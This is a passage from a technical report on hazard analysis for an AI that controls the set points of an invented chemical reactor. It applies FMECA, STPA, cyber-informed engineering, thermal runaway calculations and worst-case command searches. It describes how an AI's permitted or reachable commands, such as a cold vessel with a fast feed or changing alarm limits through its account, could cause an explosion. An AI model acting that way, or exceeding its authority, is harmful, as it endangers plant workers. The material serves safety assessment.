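Wright and colleagues describe FMECA (failure modes, effects and criticality analysis) under its shorter name, FMEA. The analyst breaks the system down into components, lists the ways each could fail, and works out what each failure would do to the whole system. For example, a valve may stick open or leak, and a controller may lose its connection. Each failure then gets scores for severity, occurrence (how often the analyst expects it) and detection, where a high score means that people are unlikely to notice the failure in time. The team multiplies the three scores to get the risk priority number and ranks the failures by it.

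Chambers applied this to the factory vehicle as well:

| Failure in the conceptual worksheet | Severity | Occurrence | Detection | Priority number |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Vision system misreads its surroundings | 9 | 5 | 7 | 315 |
| Training data is contaminated | 8 | 3 | 9 | 216 |
| Route planner fails to settle on an action | 7 | 4 | 6 | 168 |
| Attacker manipulates the sensor input for collision avoidance | 10 | 2 | 8 | 160 |

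The attack is the most severe failure in the worksheet, since the vehicle may fail to detect a real obstacle, yet it has the lowest priority number. It ranks below the indecisive route planner, whose listed effects are poor routes, erratic movements and longer journeys.

The attack gets a lower number because the scores are multiplied. It scores 10 for severity, compared with 9 for the misreading vision system, which raises its number by 11%. Its detection score adds another 14%. But its occurrence score is 2 instead of 5, which cuts the number by 60%, so the result is about half of the vision system's 315 (own arithmetic). One more step at the top of the severity scale hardly changes the product, even if it separates a serious injury from several deaths, while one more step at the bottom of the occurrence scale can double it.

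This would matter less if the occurrence score came from records. Maintenance departments know roughly how often a certain kind of valve sticks, but no comparable record exists for attacks on the sensor input of a new AI, so the 2 is a guess. With that guess, the attack ranks last. A 3 would have given it a score of 240 and second place, and a 4 would have given it 320 and first place (own arithmetic). Two reasonable people could easily disagree by that much.

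Wright and colleagues argue that failure statistics don't apply to attacks, because an attacker chooses when to act. They recommend separate or additional scoring for cyber events. The same caution applies to a learned controller in a situation missing from its training data, because there is no history from which to estimate how often it will go wrong.

The ranking did no harm in this worksheet because Chambers recommends measures against all four failures. It becomes dangerous in a list of several hundred if the team works from the top and stops at a cut-off. A safer rule when assessing an AI is to sort by severity first and keep on the list every failure that could kill someone, however rare it seems. The occurrence score can then help decide which of these failures to tackle first.

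FMECA is also harder to apply to an AI than to a valve. A valve has a handful of failure modes, but an AI that writes two set points can be wrong in as many ways as there are situations and values, and "AI gives wrong output" is too vague to analyse. Wright and colleagues also consider the method poorly suited to scenarios with several independent failures. In a reactor with a cold vessel and a running feed, none of the listed hardware has failed, because the pump and cooling work and both controllers hold the values they received. The method remains useful for the thermometer, the pump and the cooling valve, whose faults can mislead the AI or keep its commands from taking effect.

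### Unsafe commands

STPA (system-theoretic process analysis) grew out of the observation that accidents can happen without any component failing, as in the loss of the Mars Polar Lander. The analyst treats safety as a problem of control. Heikkilä and colleagues summarise the method's four steps as follows.

1. The analyst defines the losses to prevent, such as injury or a destroyed vessel, and the hazards, which in STPA are states of the whole system that could lead to those losses.
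2. The analyst draws the control structure. Controllers and the things they control appear as boxes, with the highest authority at the top. Arrows show commands and the measurements that come back.
3. For every command, the analyst looks for situations in which it would be unsafe.
4. The analyst works out how each unsafe command could come about, and how a safe command could fail to take effect.

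The third step uses a fixed set of questions. Thomas (2013) lists four ways a command can be hazardous: the controller does not give a command needed for safety, gives an unsafe one, gives a potentially safe one too early or too late, or stops it too soon or applies it for too long. Heikkilä and colleagues also include commands given in the wrong order.

These questions resemble HAZOP's guide words, but the analyst applies them to what a controller does instead of to what the process does. The answer must also include the circumstances, because "the AI runs the feed" can't be judged safe or unsafe until the analyst says when it happens. This requirement exposes the danger on the invented reactor.

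### Deriving the cold-feed hazard

For the invented reactor, the losses are injury to people and destruction of the vessel. The hazard is that the vessel holds more unreacted material than the cooling could manage if it all began to react.

The operator is at the top of the control structure, with the AI below. The AI sits above the two ordinary controllers for feed and temperature, which sit above the pump, the cooling and the vessel. Measurements of temperature and feed rate go back up the structure, but the amount of unreacted material is not reported unless someone has installed an instrument or a calculation for it. Without one, the AI would have no information about the quantity that defines the hazard, and drawing the diagram is enough to reveal this problem.

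The analyst then takes the command "run the feed" through the four questions.

| Question | Result for the command "run the feed" |
|---|---|
| Unsafe if withheld? | No danger found, because the batch only takes longer |
| Unsafe if given? | Safe at 80 °C, but in a cold vessel unreacted material accumulates |
| Unsafe if too early, too late or out of order? | Yes, if the AI speeds up the feed before the vessel has warmed |
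| Unsafe if stopped too soon or applied too long? | Yes, if the feed runs for 40 minutes in a cold vessel |

The unsafe command is therefore "feed given while the vessel is cold".

Asking the same questions about the temperature set point identifies two related actions the AI must not take. It must not lower the set point and leave the feed running, and it must not quickly reheat a vessel that already contains a large amount of unreacted material. The second is easy to overlook because warming a cold vessel looks like the obvious fix.

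A range check on each set point misses this danger, because 65 °C and a fast feed can each lie within the permitted range.

Checking the two set points together would be better but still not enough. Suppose the vessel has been at 65 °C, and the AI writes 80 °C and a fast feed at the same moment. Both set points and their combination look normal, but the vessel is still near 65 °C and will take some time to heat up, because a large mass of liquid warms slowly. The rule therefore has to block the feed while the vessel's measured temperature is below a certain limit. That limit depends on how much unreacted material the vessel can tolerate, which the analyst has to calculate.

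In the fourth step, the analyst looks for ways such a rule could fail. If the thermometer reads too high, the rule permits the feed in a vessel that is too cold for it. If the cooling valve sticks open, the AI may order the vessel to warm and then continue as though it had warmed. Heikkilä and colleagues see it as a strength of STPA that the analyst has to consider whether a command took effect, which a HAZOP team can overlook. Even if every instrument works, the AI may run a cold vessel because its score rewards output.

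This last step is also the least developed. Heikkilä and colleagues found that it lacks the defined procedure of the earlier steps. *STPA Step 4 Building Scenarios* (Thomas, 2025) proposes a more formal way to build scenarios, partly to help newcomers, who get stuck here, and partly to help reviewers find gaps. Thomas co-wrote the method's handbook, so even an advocate of the method concedes that this step needs more structure.

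If the analyst's diagram shows only the two arrows from the design documents, for feed rate and temperature, the analysis covers only the AI's nominal authority. If the AI's account has engineering rights, the diagram needs more arrows, such as one to the alarm limits, and the analyst needs to ask the same four questions about each. The analyst should therefore base the arrows on an inspection of accounts and network connections.

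### When the AI's picture of the plant is wrong

In slides from 2013, Thomas points out that accidents often happen when a controller's model of the process is incorrect. Mulvana, Marsland and colleagues built an analysis around this idea in *Implementing autonomy in nuclear robotics* (2024). They analysed a glovebox, a sealed container in which operators handle radioactive samples from outside. The glovebox and its two robot arms are real, but the AI that would identify the samples and guide them through cutting, cleaning and packaging is hypothetical.

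The team listed the decisions the AI has to make and its options for each. They then compared the real state of the glovebox with the AI's estimate of it, because hazards can arise where the two differ. In one scenario, the arm is carrying an object and keeps moving even though its own mounting frame is in the way. The team sensibly covered equipment failures in a separate FMEA.

For the invented reactor, the comparison has four cases, because the vessel may be warm or cold and the AI may believe it is either. The danger is that the AI runs the feed while the vessel is cold. It could do this because it wrongly believes the vessel is warm. It could also do this knowing the vessel is cold, if its training and instructions don't cover why that matters. Analysts would miss this last possibility if they looked only for mistaken beliefs, so they have to examine correct beliefs too.

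The glovebox analysis produced many outcomes, and the team needed severity ratings to separate those that could hurt people from those that were merely inconvenient. The team had no systematic way to show that they had considered all the relevant conditions, so they relied on peer review. Showing this will be harder for a chemical works than for a glovebox, which is a small, closed environment with controlled light, pressure and humidity.

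### Working back from the explosion

In consequence-driven cyber-informed engineering, the team starts with an outcome that the company cannot accept and works back to the commands that could produce it. Idaho National Laboratory, an American government research centre, developed the method to protect power grids and other critical infrastructure from sabotage. The team assumes from the start that a skilled and determined attacker will get into the network.

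*CCE Phase 1* (Freeman, Johnson and St. Michel, 2020) states this assumption explicitly: the attacker has every password, understands the process and can pay for the necessary equipment and expertise. The team therefore doesn't have to argue about whether anyone would get that far. The assumption also makes the method easy to adapt to AI, although it was written for human attackers. The team puts the AI in the attacker's place and assumes it can use everything within its reachable authority, without having to explain why it would want to cause an explosion.

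In the first of four phases, the team decides how much damage is unacceptable and which systems to include, and lists events that would exceed that limit. Freeman and colleagues advise including events already caused by human error, engineering failures and natural disasters, because these suggest subtler forms of sabotage than the usual ideas about hacking. The team then removes any event that nobody could cause through a computer, and scores the rest by severity, regardless of likelihood.

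In the second phase, the team maps the systems behind each remaining event, including what those systems accept without checking. In the third, it works out exactly what an attacker would need to know and have access to. In the fourth, it tries to change the equipment or the process so that no digital command can cause the physical effect. It turns to detection and other measures only where this is impossible.

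On the invented reactor, the unacceptable outcome is that the contents pass 170 °C and decompose violently. One way this can happen is that a large amount of unreacted material builds up, then starts to react and releases heat faster than the cooling can remove it. The material can build up if the vessel is cold, if the feed is too fast, or if the stirrer is off and the material doesn't mix. The team then looks for commands that would cause each condition. The AI's ordinary authority lets it set a low temperature set point or a fast feed. It doesn't have authority to stop the stirrer, but the team has to check whether its account could do so anyway.

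This route also leads to the cold-feed hazard, and it reveals further commands that an analysis of the two set points alone would have left out. It also suggests a different kind of remedy, a pump too small to deliver a dangerous feed rate, which would limit the accumulation whatever commands the AI sent.

In an example from Freeman and colleagues, the team gives each event 0, 1, 3 or 5 points on each of six criteria, multiplies the points by the criterion's weight, and adds the results. The area affected, the duration and the breadth of the attack have weight 3, confidence in the restored system and safety have weight 2, and cost has weight 1. They apply this method to a real failure at a new power plant. A power interruption disabled the control system, the oil pumps did not start, and a steam turbine ran down without lubrication. Repairs cost $12 million, and lost income came to $30 million.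 The event scored 38 of 70 possible points, or 54%.

Adding the scores avoids the distortion from a guessed probability, but an event that causes severe harm can still get a low total. An event with the highest score for safety, which may mean several deaths, and zero for everything else would receive 10 points, or 14%. Raising the weight of safety to 3 would increase this only to 20% (own arithmetic). A real explosion would also score for duration and cost, and the example weights come from electricity supply, where long outages are the main concern. Freeman and colleagues expect each company to choose its own weights. Even so, a chemical plant would do better to treat any possible death as unacceptable before adding up points.

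The main weakness of this analysis is that it covers only the outcomes people thought to list. Working backwards from an explosion will not reveal a slow release of toxic gas. The analysis also deliberately leaves out lesser accidents, even though they may happen far more often. Freeman and colleagues warn that the collected documents amount to a roadmap for an attacker. If an AI agent can search the company's files, those documents should be stored where the agent cannot access them.

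### How the methods compare

The *STPA Primer*, which advocates the method, claims that the causes STPA identifies are a superset of those found by other techniques. Heikkilä and colleagues report a similar claim in the handbook by Leveson and Thomas, which says that in all evaluations comparing them, STPA found every scenario the traditional methods found, and more. They point out that the handbook cites no studies for this. Leveson and Thomas left out references on purpose because they were writing a teaching text, but readers cannot check the claim there.

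Heikkilä and colleagues compared STPA and HAZOP on a design for self-driving carriers in a container terminal, where the carriers share the roads with trucks and pedestrians. Three researchers applied STPA and two applied HAZOP, working from the same description for a similar length of time. The teams found mostly the same scenarios, largely because both methods lead analysts to examine the timing and order of commands.

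Heikkilä and colleagues do not report how many hazards each team found. They chose to base their judgement on the participants' experience instead of counts, and the teams had exchanged some ideas at the beginning. They also reviewed earlier comparisons, several from the process industry, but could not conclude that either method was clearly better. Counts would be hard to interpret anyway, because one team may record as a single hazard what another splits into five. A more useful experiment would give several teams a plant with known dangers and see which ones each team missed.

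The clearest difference they found is that HAZOP is based on the assumption that a system is safe as long as it does what its designers intended, so it gives little help when the intention itself is at fault. STPA can handle a system that works as designed but is still dangerous in some situations. The AI on the invented reactor would be such a system if its designers allowed it to set 65 °C and a fast feed. STPA also concentrates on the worst cases, while a HAZOP team records many deviations that turn out to be trivial. But STPA requires considerably more training, and its long written results are hard to take in quickly. Neither method includes guidance on which hazards to tackle first.

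Wright and colleagues also rated the methods against twelve principles for protecting engineered systems from cyber attack. STPA met seven, and HAZOP and FMEA met five each. The principles are Idaho National Laboratory's own and cover both the engineered system and the organisation that runs it, from simpler designs to supply chains and staff culture. The ratings are therefore weak evidence of which method finds more of the dangerous commands.

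Rajiv Murali, a product safety engineer at the technology company Thales, would choose the method according to the AI's role. At the Hazards Forum's *AI workshop*, he recommended the accident model behind STPA for AI that assists people or automates tasks. For autonomous systems, he wanted additional methods from the field of safety of the intended function, because such systems can cause harm without any failure. In practice the boundary is less sharp, since the AI on the invented reactor only writes set points but can also cause an explosion with every component working.

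Chambers and colleagues found that language models are already widely used to support risk assessment, and their survey identified inaccurate assessments as a risk. A model used to fill in the worksheets can suggest deviations that a tired team has overlooked, but it is a poor choice for ruling out hazards, particularly if the AI under assessment is a similar model that may share its gaps.

For the invented reactor, it makes sense to start with the explosion and work backwards, since this takes little time and shows which equipment matters. The next step is to ask the four STPA questions about the AI's commands, including commands it can send only because its account allows them. The plant's existing HAZOP is a useful check on the result, because it records what experienced people already know about the process. The last step is an FMECA of the pump, the cooling valve and the thermometer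 that the cold-feed rule depends on.

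## Calculating what a wrong action does to the plant

Hazard analysis showed that a command to run the invented reactor's feed while the vessel is cold would be dangerous, but it gave no figures. The team still has to calculate how cold is too cold, how bad the accident would be and how long anyone would have to prevent it. They do this by working out the physical effects step by step, from the command to the people it could hurt.

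### How hot the batch could get

The usual calculation assumes that the cooling fails at the worst moment. Stoessel (2020), in *Thermal Process Safety*, asks what temperature the vessel would reach if everything that had not yet reacted then did so. He calls this the maximum temperature of the synthesis reaction (MTSR), the synthesis being the reaction the plant is meant to run:

highest temperature = starting temperature + unreacted share × warming if the whole charge reacted without cooling

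Leaving out the cooling altogether is less extreme than it sounds. A large reactor has little surface for its volume, so Industria Química, a Spanish trade magazine, compares one that has lost its cooling to a perfectly insulated flask. For the invented reactor, the formula gives these results:

| Operation (all figures invented) | Calculation | Highest temperature |
|---|---|---|
| Normal, 80 °C | 80 + 0.25 × 150 | 117.5 °C |
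| Slightly cold, 75 °C | 75 + 0.40 × 150 | 135 °C |
| Cold with fast feed, 65 °C | 65 + 0.75 × 150 | 177.5 °C |

The contents decompose violently above 170 °C. If the cooling fails, normal operation stays 52.5 °C below that limit, but the AI's cold, fast feed goes 7.5 °C above it. The lower temperature made the batch dangerous, even though it looks cautious, because it reduced the starting point by only 15 °C while the extra unreacted material added 75 °C (own arithmetic).

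Real reactions can behave this way too. In *Insights into maximum temperature of synthesis reactions in isothermal homogeneous semibatch reactors*, Guo, Li and colleagues (2018) studied reactors that run at constant temperature while one reactant flows in. They found that for slow or strongly heat-producing reactions, the MTSR tends to be lowest at one operating temperature. Just below that temperature, further cooling raises the MTSR. The lower limit of an AI's permitted temperature range therefore needs as much calculation as the upper limit, and it has to depend on the feed rate.

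The 7.5 °C excess is small compared with the likely errors in the inputs. If the unreacted share were 69% instead of 75%, or the full warming 139 °C instead of 150 °C, the invented reactor would stay just below 170 °C (own arithmetic). The errors could just as well go the other way, so they are no reason to permit the command. If the AI warmed the vessel back to 80 °C before the accumulated material began to react, the temperature could reach as much as 80 + 0.75 × 150 = 192.5 °C. This is an upper bound because some of the material would react during the warming.

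The single limit of 170 °C is a simplification as well. Decomposition has no sharp threshold, because a mixture that survives an hour at one temperature may not survive a day. Engineers therefore calculate how long the decomposition would take to reach its fastest rate if no heat escaped. Teaching notes from Purdue University give the formula as

time to maximum rate = c × R × T² / (q × E)

where c is the heat capacity of the mixture, R the gas constant, T the absolute starting temperature, q the rate of heat release at that temperature and E the activation energy, which measures how strongly the reaction speeds up with temperature. Since q rises exponentially with temperature, the time shrinks quickly as the mixture gets hotter. Stoessel treats a runaway as unlikely if this time is at least 24 hours, because staff then have a day to recover the situation, and as likely if it is eight hours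 or less.

He then sorts processes into five classes of criticality by comparing the MTSR with the normal temperature, the temperature that gives those 24 hours, and a technical limit such as the boiling point. In one of his comparisons, a process falls into either class 2, which needs no special measures, or class 5, which calls for a redesign or emergency measures, depending only on the feed. An AI that controls the feed rate can therefore move a plant out of the class on which its owners based their safety case.

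The heat figures come from a calorimeter, an instrument that measures the heat a sample gives off. The one in Stoessel's lecture takes samples of about 0.1 to 1 gram, and in one test it measured 290 joules per gram from the intended reaction and 725 from the decomposition that followed. The unreacted share is less constant than these figures because it depends on operating conditions as well as chemistry, according to *Investigation into Maximum Temperature of Synthesis Reaction and Accumulation*. A share measured for the normal recipe no longer applies once an AI varies the recipe, so the laboratory has to measure it at the combined extremes of the AI's permitted range, especially where the vessel is coldest and the feed fastest.

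### From a hot vessel to injured people

Each later link needs its own model, and the errors carry forward from one to the next.

| Link | Usual model | Main uncertainty |
|---|---|---|
| Command to process response | Heat balance, or a simulation of the plant and its controllers | Reaction rates outside normal conditions |
| Loss of containment | Pressure from vapour and gas, compared with the strength of the vessel and the capacity of its relief system | Gas produced by decomposition |
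| Size of release | Flow through a hole or relief pipe | Size of the hole, and how much liquid leaves with the vapour |
| Fire, explosion or toxic cloud | Dispersion model for the cloud, then a heat-radiation or blast model | Wind, time of ignition, and how closely equipment surrounds the cloud |
| People exposed | Map of where people are, with curves relating dose to injury | Who is nearby, and scarce data on human exposure |
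| Severity class | Company table of injuries, damage and pollution | Where the company draws the boundaries |

Some assessments describe the consequences of a wrong action without calculating them. *Vulnerability Assessment of Industrial Control System with an Improved CVSS* (2023) lists 30 attack scenarios for a stirred reactor and their consequences, which include leakage, fire and explosion. For attacks that block commands, the table gives "No control action and no state change". That can be true of a reactor in a steady state, but it was false of the ICI batch reactor, where the computer froze the controls just after the catalyst went in. A calculation would have shown the difference because it has to start from a particular state.

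Stoessel works through most of the links in a numerical example. A vessel holds 2,500 kg of a mixture in acetone at 40 °C, with up to 30% of the material unreacted. The full charge could warm the mixture by 135 °C, so the unreacted part could bring it to about 81 °C (the MTSR). Decomposition is not the immediate concern, because even at 130 °C it would take 24 hours to run away. But acetone boils at 56 °C, so the heat that would have warmed the batch from 56 to 81 °C evaporates 203 kg of acetone instead. If that vapour were diluted evenly with air to the lowest concentration that can burn, it would fill 5,885 cubic metres, a cube with sides of about 18 metres (own arithmetic).

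A real cloud doesn't mix evenly. It is too rich to burn near the vent and too thin at the edges, so the volume only indicates the scale of the problem. The condenser, which turns the vapour back into liquid, determines whether a cloud forms at all. At the boiling point the reaction releases 200 kW and the condenser can remove 250 kW, so the vapour stays in the system as long as the condenser works. If the condenser shares its cooling water with the reactor, the failure that starts the boiling also disables the condenser. An analyst assessing an AI would have to check whether one account can access both the reactor's cooling and the condenser.

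For the links after the release, Stoessel uses a different scenario, in which the cold-water supply fails late in the feed and flammable vapour escapes. He puts the chance of ignition at one in 100 and assumes that operators are always present. He estimates one or two deaths, which puts the scenario in the highest of his four severity classes. The ignition figure is a judgement and would be hard to defend against someone who preferred one in ten. The assumption about operators is sensible, because people tend to walk over to a reactor that is behaving abnormally.

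Stoessel also has a quicker measure of severity, based on how much the mixture could heat itself. A rise of less than 50 °C is low if no pressure develops, and a rise of more than 200 °C is high. In the acetone example, the intended reaction contributes 135 °C and the decomposition 89 °C. Either alone would be medium, but the total of 224 °C is high. The invented reactor's 150 °C is medium only because it leaves out the decomposition.

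A plant can release toxic material without a vessel bursting. *Chemical Reaction Safety Workshop* (Salim and Sharratt, 2019) describes the July 1976 accident near Seveso, Italy, where staff interrupted a batch before they had finished the final step, distilling off the ethylene glycol. The next day a bursting disc on the reactor ruptured, and toxic material escaped. The analyst therefore has to calculate where a relief system discharges and include "the AI stops the batch before it is finished" among the actions that could lead to a release.

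### How long there is to intervene

Many hazard studies don't consider how long a hazard takes to develop. *Novel Method for the Determination of Process Safety Time* attributes this to a shortage of easily available tools for simulating how a process changes over time. Without that information, nobody can tell whether a safeguard would act soon enough.

Gould (2025), in *Avoid utility disruptions in refinery operations*, argues that the process safety time, the time from the initiating event to the accident, is of little use to a designer by itself, because an automatic shutdown cannot begin until a measurement reaches its trip point. He divides this time into the periods before and after the trip point is reached, and the safeguard can act only in the second.

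Gould's case study in PTQ's *Revamps 2025 Issue* (2025) concerns the steam system of a British refinery. Spray water cools the steam to 230 °C before it enters old pipework designed for at most 280 °C. When engineers simulated the loss of all the spray water, the steam passed 280 °C within six seconds and reached the trip point of 400 °C after 3 minutes 47 seconds. The pipe wall heated more slowly and reached 280 °C after 5 minutes 6 seconds. That left 1 minute 19 seconds for the shutdown. Gould estimates that the sensor, logic and valve together need 15 to 60 seconds. The sensor accounts for up to 40 of those seconds because its protective metal sleeve has to warm up first.

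The engineers also simulated the loss of only one of the two water supplies. The steam levelled off at 393 °C, below the 400 °C trip point but still hot enough to damage the pipe. Gould's design adds a lower trip point at 280 °C, with a five-minute delay to give the ordinary controls a chance to recover. The steam reached this point after 44 seconds. After the delay, 1 minute 12 seconds remained, for a total of 6 minutes 56 seconds.

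The simulation in the PTQ article assumes that the control valve stays where it was, partly because nobody knows the controller's settings at the design stage. An assessment of an AI should make the harsher assumption that the AI continues to act wrongly, because it may have caused the problem. On the invented reactor, the AI might respond to the first signs of heat by speeding up the feed.

A simpler method estimates the time left before a limit is reached by dividing the distance to the limit by the rate of change. Akintoye and Harrow (2016), in *Determination of Alarm Safety Response Time*, applied it to a distillation column in a para-xylene plant and checked the results by simulation. In one scenario, they shut a valve at the top of the column and followed the pressure from the alarm at 0.9 bar to the design limit of 5.3 bar. In all three scenarios, the time was well below the 20 to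 30 minutes that industry guidance recommends for an operator to respond to a safety alarm. They concluded that these alarms did not count as effective protection layers.

Akintoye and Harrow quote the standard definition of process safety time, which starts at the failure, but they measure it from the alarm. In the invented reactor, a dangerous amount of material takes 40 minutes to build up in the cold vessel, and the runaway then takes 6 minutes to reach 170 °C. If the runaway starts as soon as that amount has built up, the process safety time is 46 minutes from the failure (own arithmetic), but less than 6 minutes from a high-temperature alarm. A team that compared the 46 minutes with the recommended 20 to 30 would conclude that the operator had plenty of time, although no temperature alarm would sound for the first 40.

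Dividing distance by rate also fails in a runaway because the rate keeps rising. In Stoessel's acetone example, the reaction releases 50 kW at 40 °C (own arithmetic) and 200 kW at 56 °C, even though some of the material has been used up by then. An estimate based on the first few degrees of warming would greatly overstate the time left.

### Injecting faults into a simulator or test rig

Engineers can calculate the effect of one cooling failure on one vessel by hand. This becomes impractical when several controllers react to each other, so engineers introduce the fault in a simulator instead. *AI Safety Assurance in Electric Vehicles* (2025) describes this method, fault injection, as a way to make faults happen sooner and see how a system handles them. Engineers inject faults into software models early in development and into real hardware later, for example by disturbing the power supply.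 In the paper's experiment, an AI that estimates battery charge received input signals stuck at fixed values.

The analyst runs a plant simulator in a normal state, replaces one reading or command with a wrong one, and lets everything else respond. The run shows which limit the plant reaches first and how long it takes. *Adversarial Regression for Detecting Attacks in Cyber-Physical Systems* (2018) simulated an attacker who could see every measurement in the Tennessee Eastman plant and added calculated errors to the sensor readings. The controllers kept responding to the false values, and after two hours the true reactor pressure passed the safety limit of 3,000 kPa. Because the attacker chose the errors deliberately, this result represents a bad case rather than an average sensor fault.

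With an AI in the loop, the analyst can inject faults in two places. Sending the AI false readings shows how that particular AI responds. Replacing the AI's commands with wrong ones shows what the plant does, and that result remains valid when the company installs a new version of the AI. On the invented reactor, the analyst would command 65 °C and a fast feed, remove the cooling after 40 minutes and record the temperature.

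A simulator usually contains an idealised copy of the control system. A hardware test rig replaces part of that copy with real equipment, which exposes the delays and weaknesses of actual devices and network protocols. *iFAN Ecosystem* (2026) describes a rig that connects industrial controllers to a full-scope nuclear plant simulator of the kind used to train operators. The real hardware controls a few important quantities, such as the water level in a steam generator, and the simulator models the rest of the plant.

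A test rig is useful in an AI assessment because it can reveal details that a diagram gets wrong. A rig for the invented reactor could show whether the controller really rejects a set point of 55 °C and whether the AI's account can change an alarm limit. CISA and its partners recommend using test infrastructure, where possible, before putting an AI into a production system, and testing for delay and compatibility as part of the integration.

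### Searching for the worst permitted sequence

Fault injection tests only the faults that somebody chose, and a sequence of permitted commands can be dangerous without looking like a fault. Suppose that every ten minutes the invented reactor's AI picks one of seven temperatures, from 60 to 90 °C in steps of five, and one of three feed rates. In 40 minutes it can produce 194,481 command sequences (own arithmetic). A computer can search them for the worst one.

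Engineers call this kind of search falsification, because it tries to disprove the claim that a system is safe. It needs a number that measures how close each run came to an accident. In a small example from *Finding Safety Violations of AI-Enabled Control Systems* (Shi, Yang and colleagues, 2024), a quantity that has to stay below 1.0 is 0.5 at the start and 1.2 a moment later. Subtracting each value from the limit gives 0.5 and −0.2. The run's safety margin is the smaller of the two, −0.2, and a negative margin means the system broke the rule.

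*RampoNN* (2025) states the whole task as an optimisation problem: find the starting state and the sequence of allowed inputs that make the margin as small as possible. One common method, simulated annealing, simulates a random sequence, then repeatedly changes it slightly and simulates it again. It keeps changes that shrink the margin, and occasionally keeps one that enlarges it to avoid getting stuck near a mediocre solution. It stops when the margin becomes negative or the computing budget runs out.

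The choice of margin matters a great deal on the invented reactor. If the analyst measures the margin from the vessel's current temperature to 170 °C, a vessel at 65 °C has a margin of 105 °C and seems safer than one at 80 °C. The search would then favour warm vessels and might never try the cold, fast feed for long enough. If the analyst instead uses the temperature the vessel would reach without cooling, normal operation has a margin of 52.5 °C and the cold, fast feed has a margin of −7.5 °C (own arithmetic). The search can then follow the falling margin during the quiet 40 minutes, before any thermometer shows a problem.

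Shi and colleagues tested a faster version of the search on eight publicly available control systems with AI controllers. Running a neural network thousands of times is slow, so their tool first builds a simple program that imitates the AI and uses it to guide the search. With the same number of trials, its success rate was 83.5% higher than a leading existing tool's, and it found a single violation 12.8 times faster. It also found violations of a wider variety of safety rules, whereas an ordinary search tends to find the easiest violation repeatedly. These results don't show how well the tool would work on a chemical plant, where simulating even one batch may take a long time.

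Jang and colleagues reduce the simulation effort in a different way. Their search concentrates on conditions near the boundary between success and failure, and it needed 152 simulated runs where comparable methods needed 280 to 320. It also favours conditions that the plant is likely to meet. That suits judging whether a controller is good enough for ordinary use, but a search for the worst case should not skip a condition because it is rare.

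Both studies examine what a given AI would do under stress. Assessors also need to know what would happen to the plant if the AI did the worst it could, and older security research comes closer to measuring that. In *Learning-Guided Network Fuzzing for Testing Cyber-Physical System Defences* (2019), a search guided by machine learning sent commands directly to the pumps and valves of a working test plant that treats about five gallons of water per minute, overriding the plant's own controllers to try to drive pressures, flows and levels out of their safe ranges. *Identifying Vulnerabilities of Industrial Control Systems using Evolutionary Multiobjective Optimisation* (2020) searched for the least effort needed to shut down the simulated Tennessee Eastman plant. An analyst can use the same techniques but limit the search to the authority the AI could reach. Nobody should run such a search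 on a real reactor, so its value depends on how well the simulator matches the plant.

A search that finds no unsafe sequence doesn't prove that the plant is safe, because it may have reached its search limit before finding one. *RampoNN* reduces this problem by first sorting the possible sequences into provably safe, provably unsafe and uncertain, then searching only the uncertain ones. Both the proof and the search apply to a model of the plant, not the plant itself.

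### Simulators in extreme states

A worst-case search drives the simulator into extreme states, where engineers have the least data to check it against. Jang and colleagues, for example, compared their simulated paper machine with production records they had set aside, and checked that the values, their variation over time and the response to sudden changes matched. This is good practice, but production records mostly describe a machine that is running normally, so a close match is little evidence that the simulator is accurate in states the machine has never been in.

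Some simulators stop before an accident begins. The simulated Tennessee Eastman plant shuts down when pressure, temperature or a level reaches its limit, so it can show that a wrong command raises the pressure to 3,000 kPa but not what happens to the vessel afterwards. *Adversarial Regression* warns that such a pressure can result in an explosion, but this warning is based on the meaning of the limit, not on a simulated explosion.

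A missing reaction is a more dangerous gap. Stoessel describes a process at 30 °C in which the whole feed enters at once by mistake. The intended reaction would heat the mixture by 170 °C, to 200 °C, but on the way it sets off a decomposition, and the final temperature is 626 °C. A simulator that contained only the intended reaction would show the temperature levelling off at 200 °C, which is 426 °C too low (own arithmetic). Similarly, a simulator built to optimise the invented reactor might show the cold, fast feed settling at 177.5 °C, when the real contents would already be decomposing.

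The choice of equations can change the result even when the physics is familiar. In a master's thesis at Aalborg University, Outomuro calculated how quickly a protective valve had to close to keep the pressure in a pipe system from rising too far, and the answer depended on which established model of pipe flow the simulation used. Running two models and designing for the shorter time takes little extra work.

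An AI's own safety check can have the same weakness. In Alhazmi's experiments, software simulated many of the model's proposed changes six hours ahead before accepting them. Alhazmi left the disturbance affecting the plant out of this simulation, because nobody in a real control room would know it, so the check tested each action on a plant without the disturbance.

Simulation is still useful, but these problems limit what its results can support. The simplest remedy is to count any run that leaves the tested range as an accident, whatever the simulator shows afterwards. For the invented reactor, the run ends at 170 °C. The team then checks the worst sequences by hand with Stoessel's formula and sends the conditions to a laboratory for a calorimeter test. A search may report a danger that exists only because of a mistake in the simulator, and this check would catch it. Dangers that the simulator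 misses are harder to catch, so the calorimeter tests should also include some conditions that the search classified as safe.

### Harm through extra demands on safeguards

All the calculations so far begin with a command or reading that changes the process within hours. An AI can also do harm over months without sending the plant any commands. The nuclear regulators of Canada, Britain and the United States give an example in *Considerations for Developing Artificial Intelligence Systems in Nuclear Applications* (CNSC, UK ONR and US NRC, 2024). An AI analyses maintenance data from the turbine of a nuclear power station and works out which maintenance tasks the operator could reduce. Although the turbine is not part of the reactor's protection, reducing its maintenance can affect safety by making the turbine trip more often without good reason. Each time, the reactor has to trip as well, and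 its safety systems have to work.

If trips double and the protection fails equally often per trip, accidents caused by its failure double too. A plant with an unreliable turbine may also exceed the one demand a year that HSE's low-demand category allows, which can undermine the original design.

This kind of effect is easy to miss. CISA and its partners work through a fictional case that looks very similar, in which an AI predicts failures of an industrial generator 30 days ahead. The only risk they list for wrong predictions is that the company replaces equipment too early. They require reliable detection of failures, but they don't examine how a missed failure would affect the rest of the plant. One of their measures of success is a 15% cut in maintenance costs, which encourages the same reductions that worry the nuclear regulators.

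To find such effects, the analyst has to identify which equipment would fail more often if the AI's advice were wrong, and which safeguards would then have to act. Suppose a separate AI schedules maintenance for the invented reactor's cooling pump and postpones it too long. If the pump failed in normal operation, the batch would reach 117.5 °C at most, well below the limit, but during a cold, fast feed it could reach 177.5 °C. Analysts who assessed each AI separately could miss this, because they would assume that the other part of the plant was working normally.

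## Testing which safeguards would stop the accident

If the cooling fails after a cold, fast feed, the invented reactor can reach 177.5 °C, and its contents decompose violently above 170 °C. Engineers chose each of the plant's safeguards with a particular accident in mind, and it may do nothing against another, so a long list of safeguards proves little. The team therefore takes one accident at a time and works out which safeguards would stop it.

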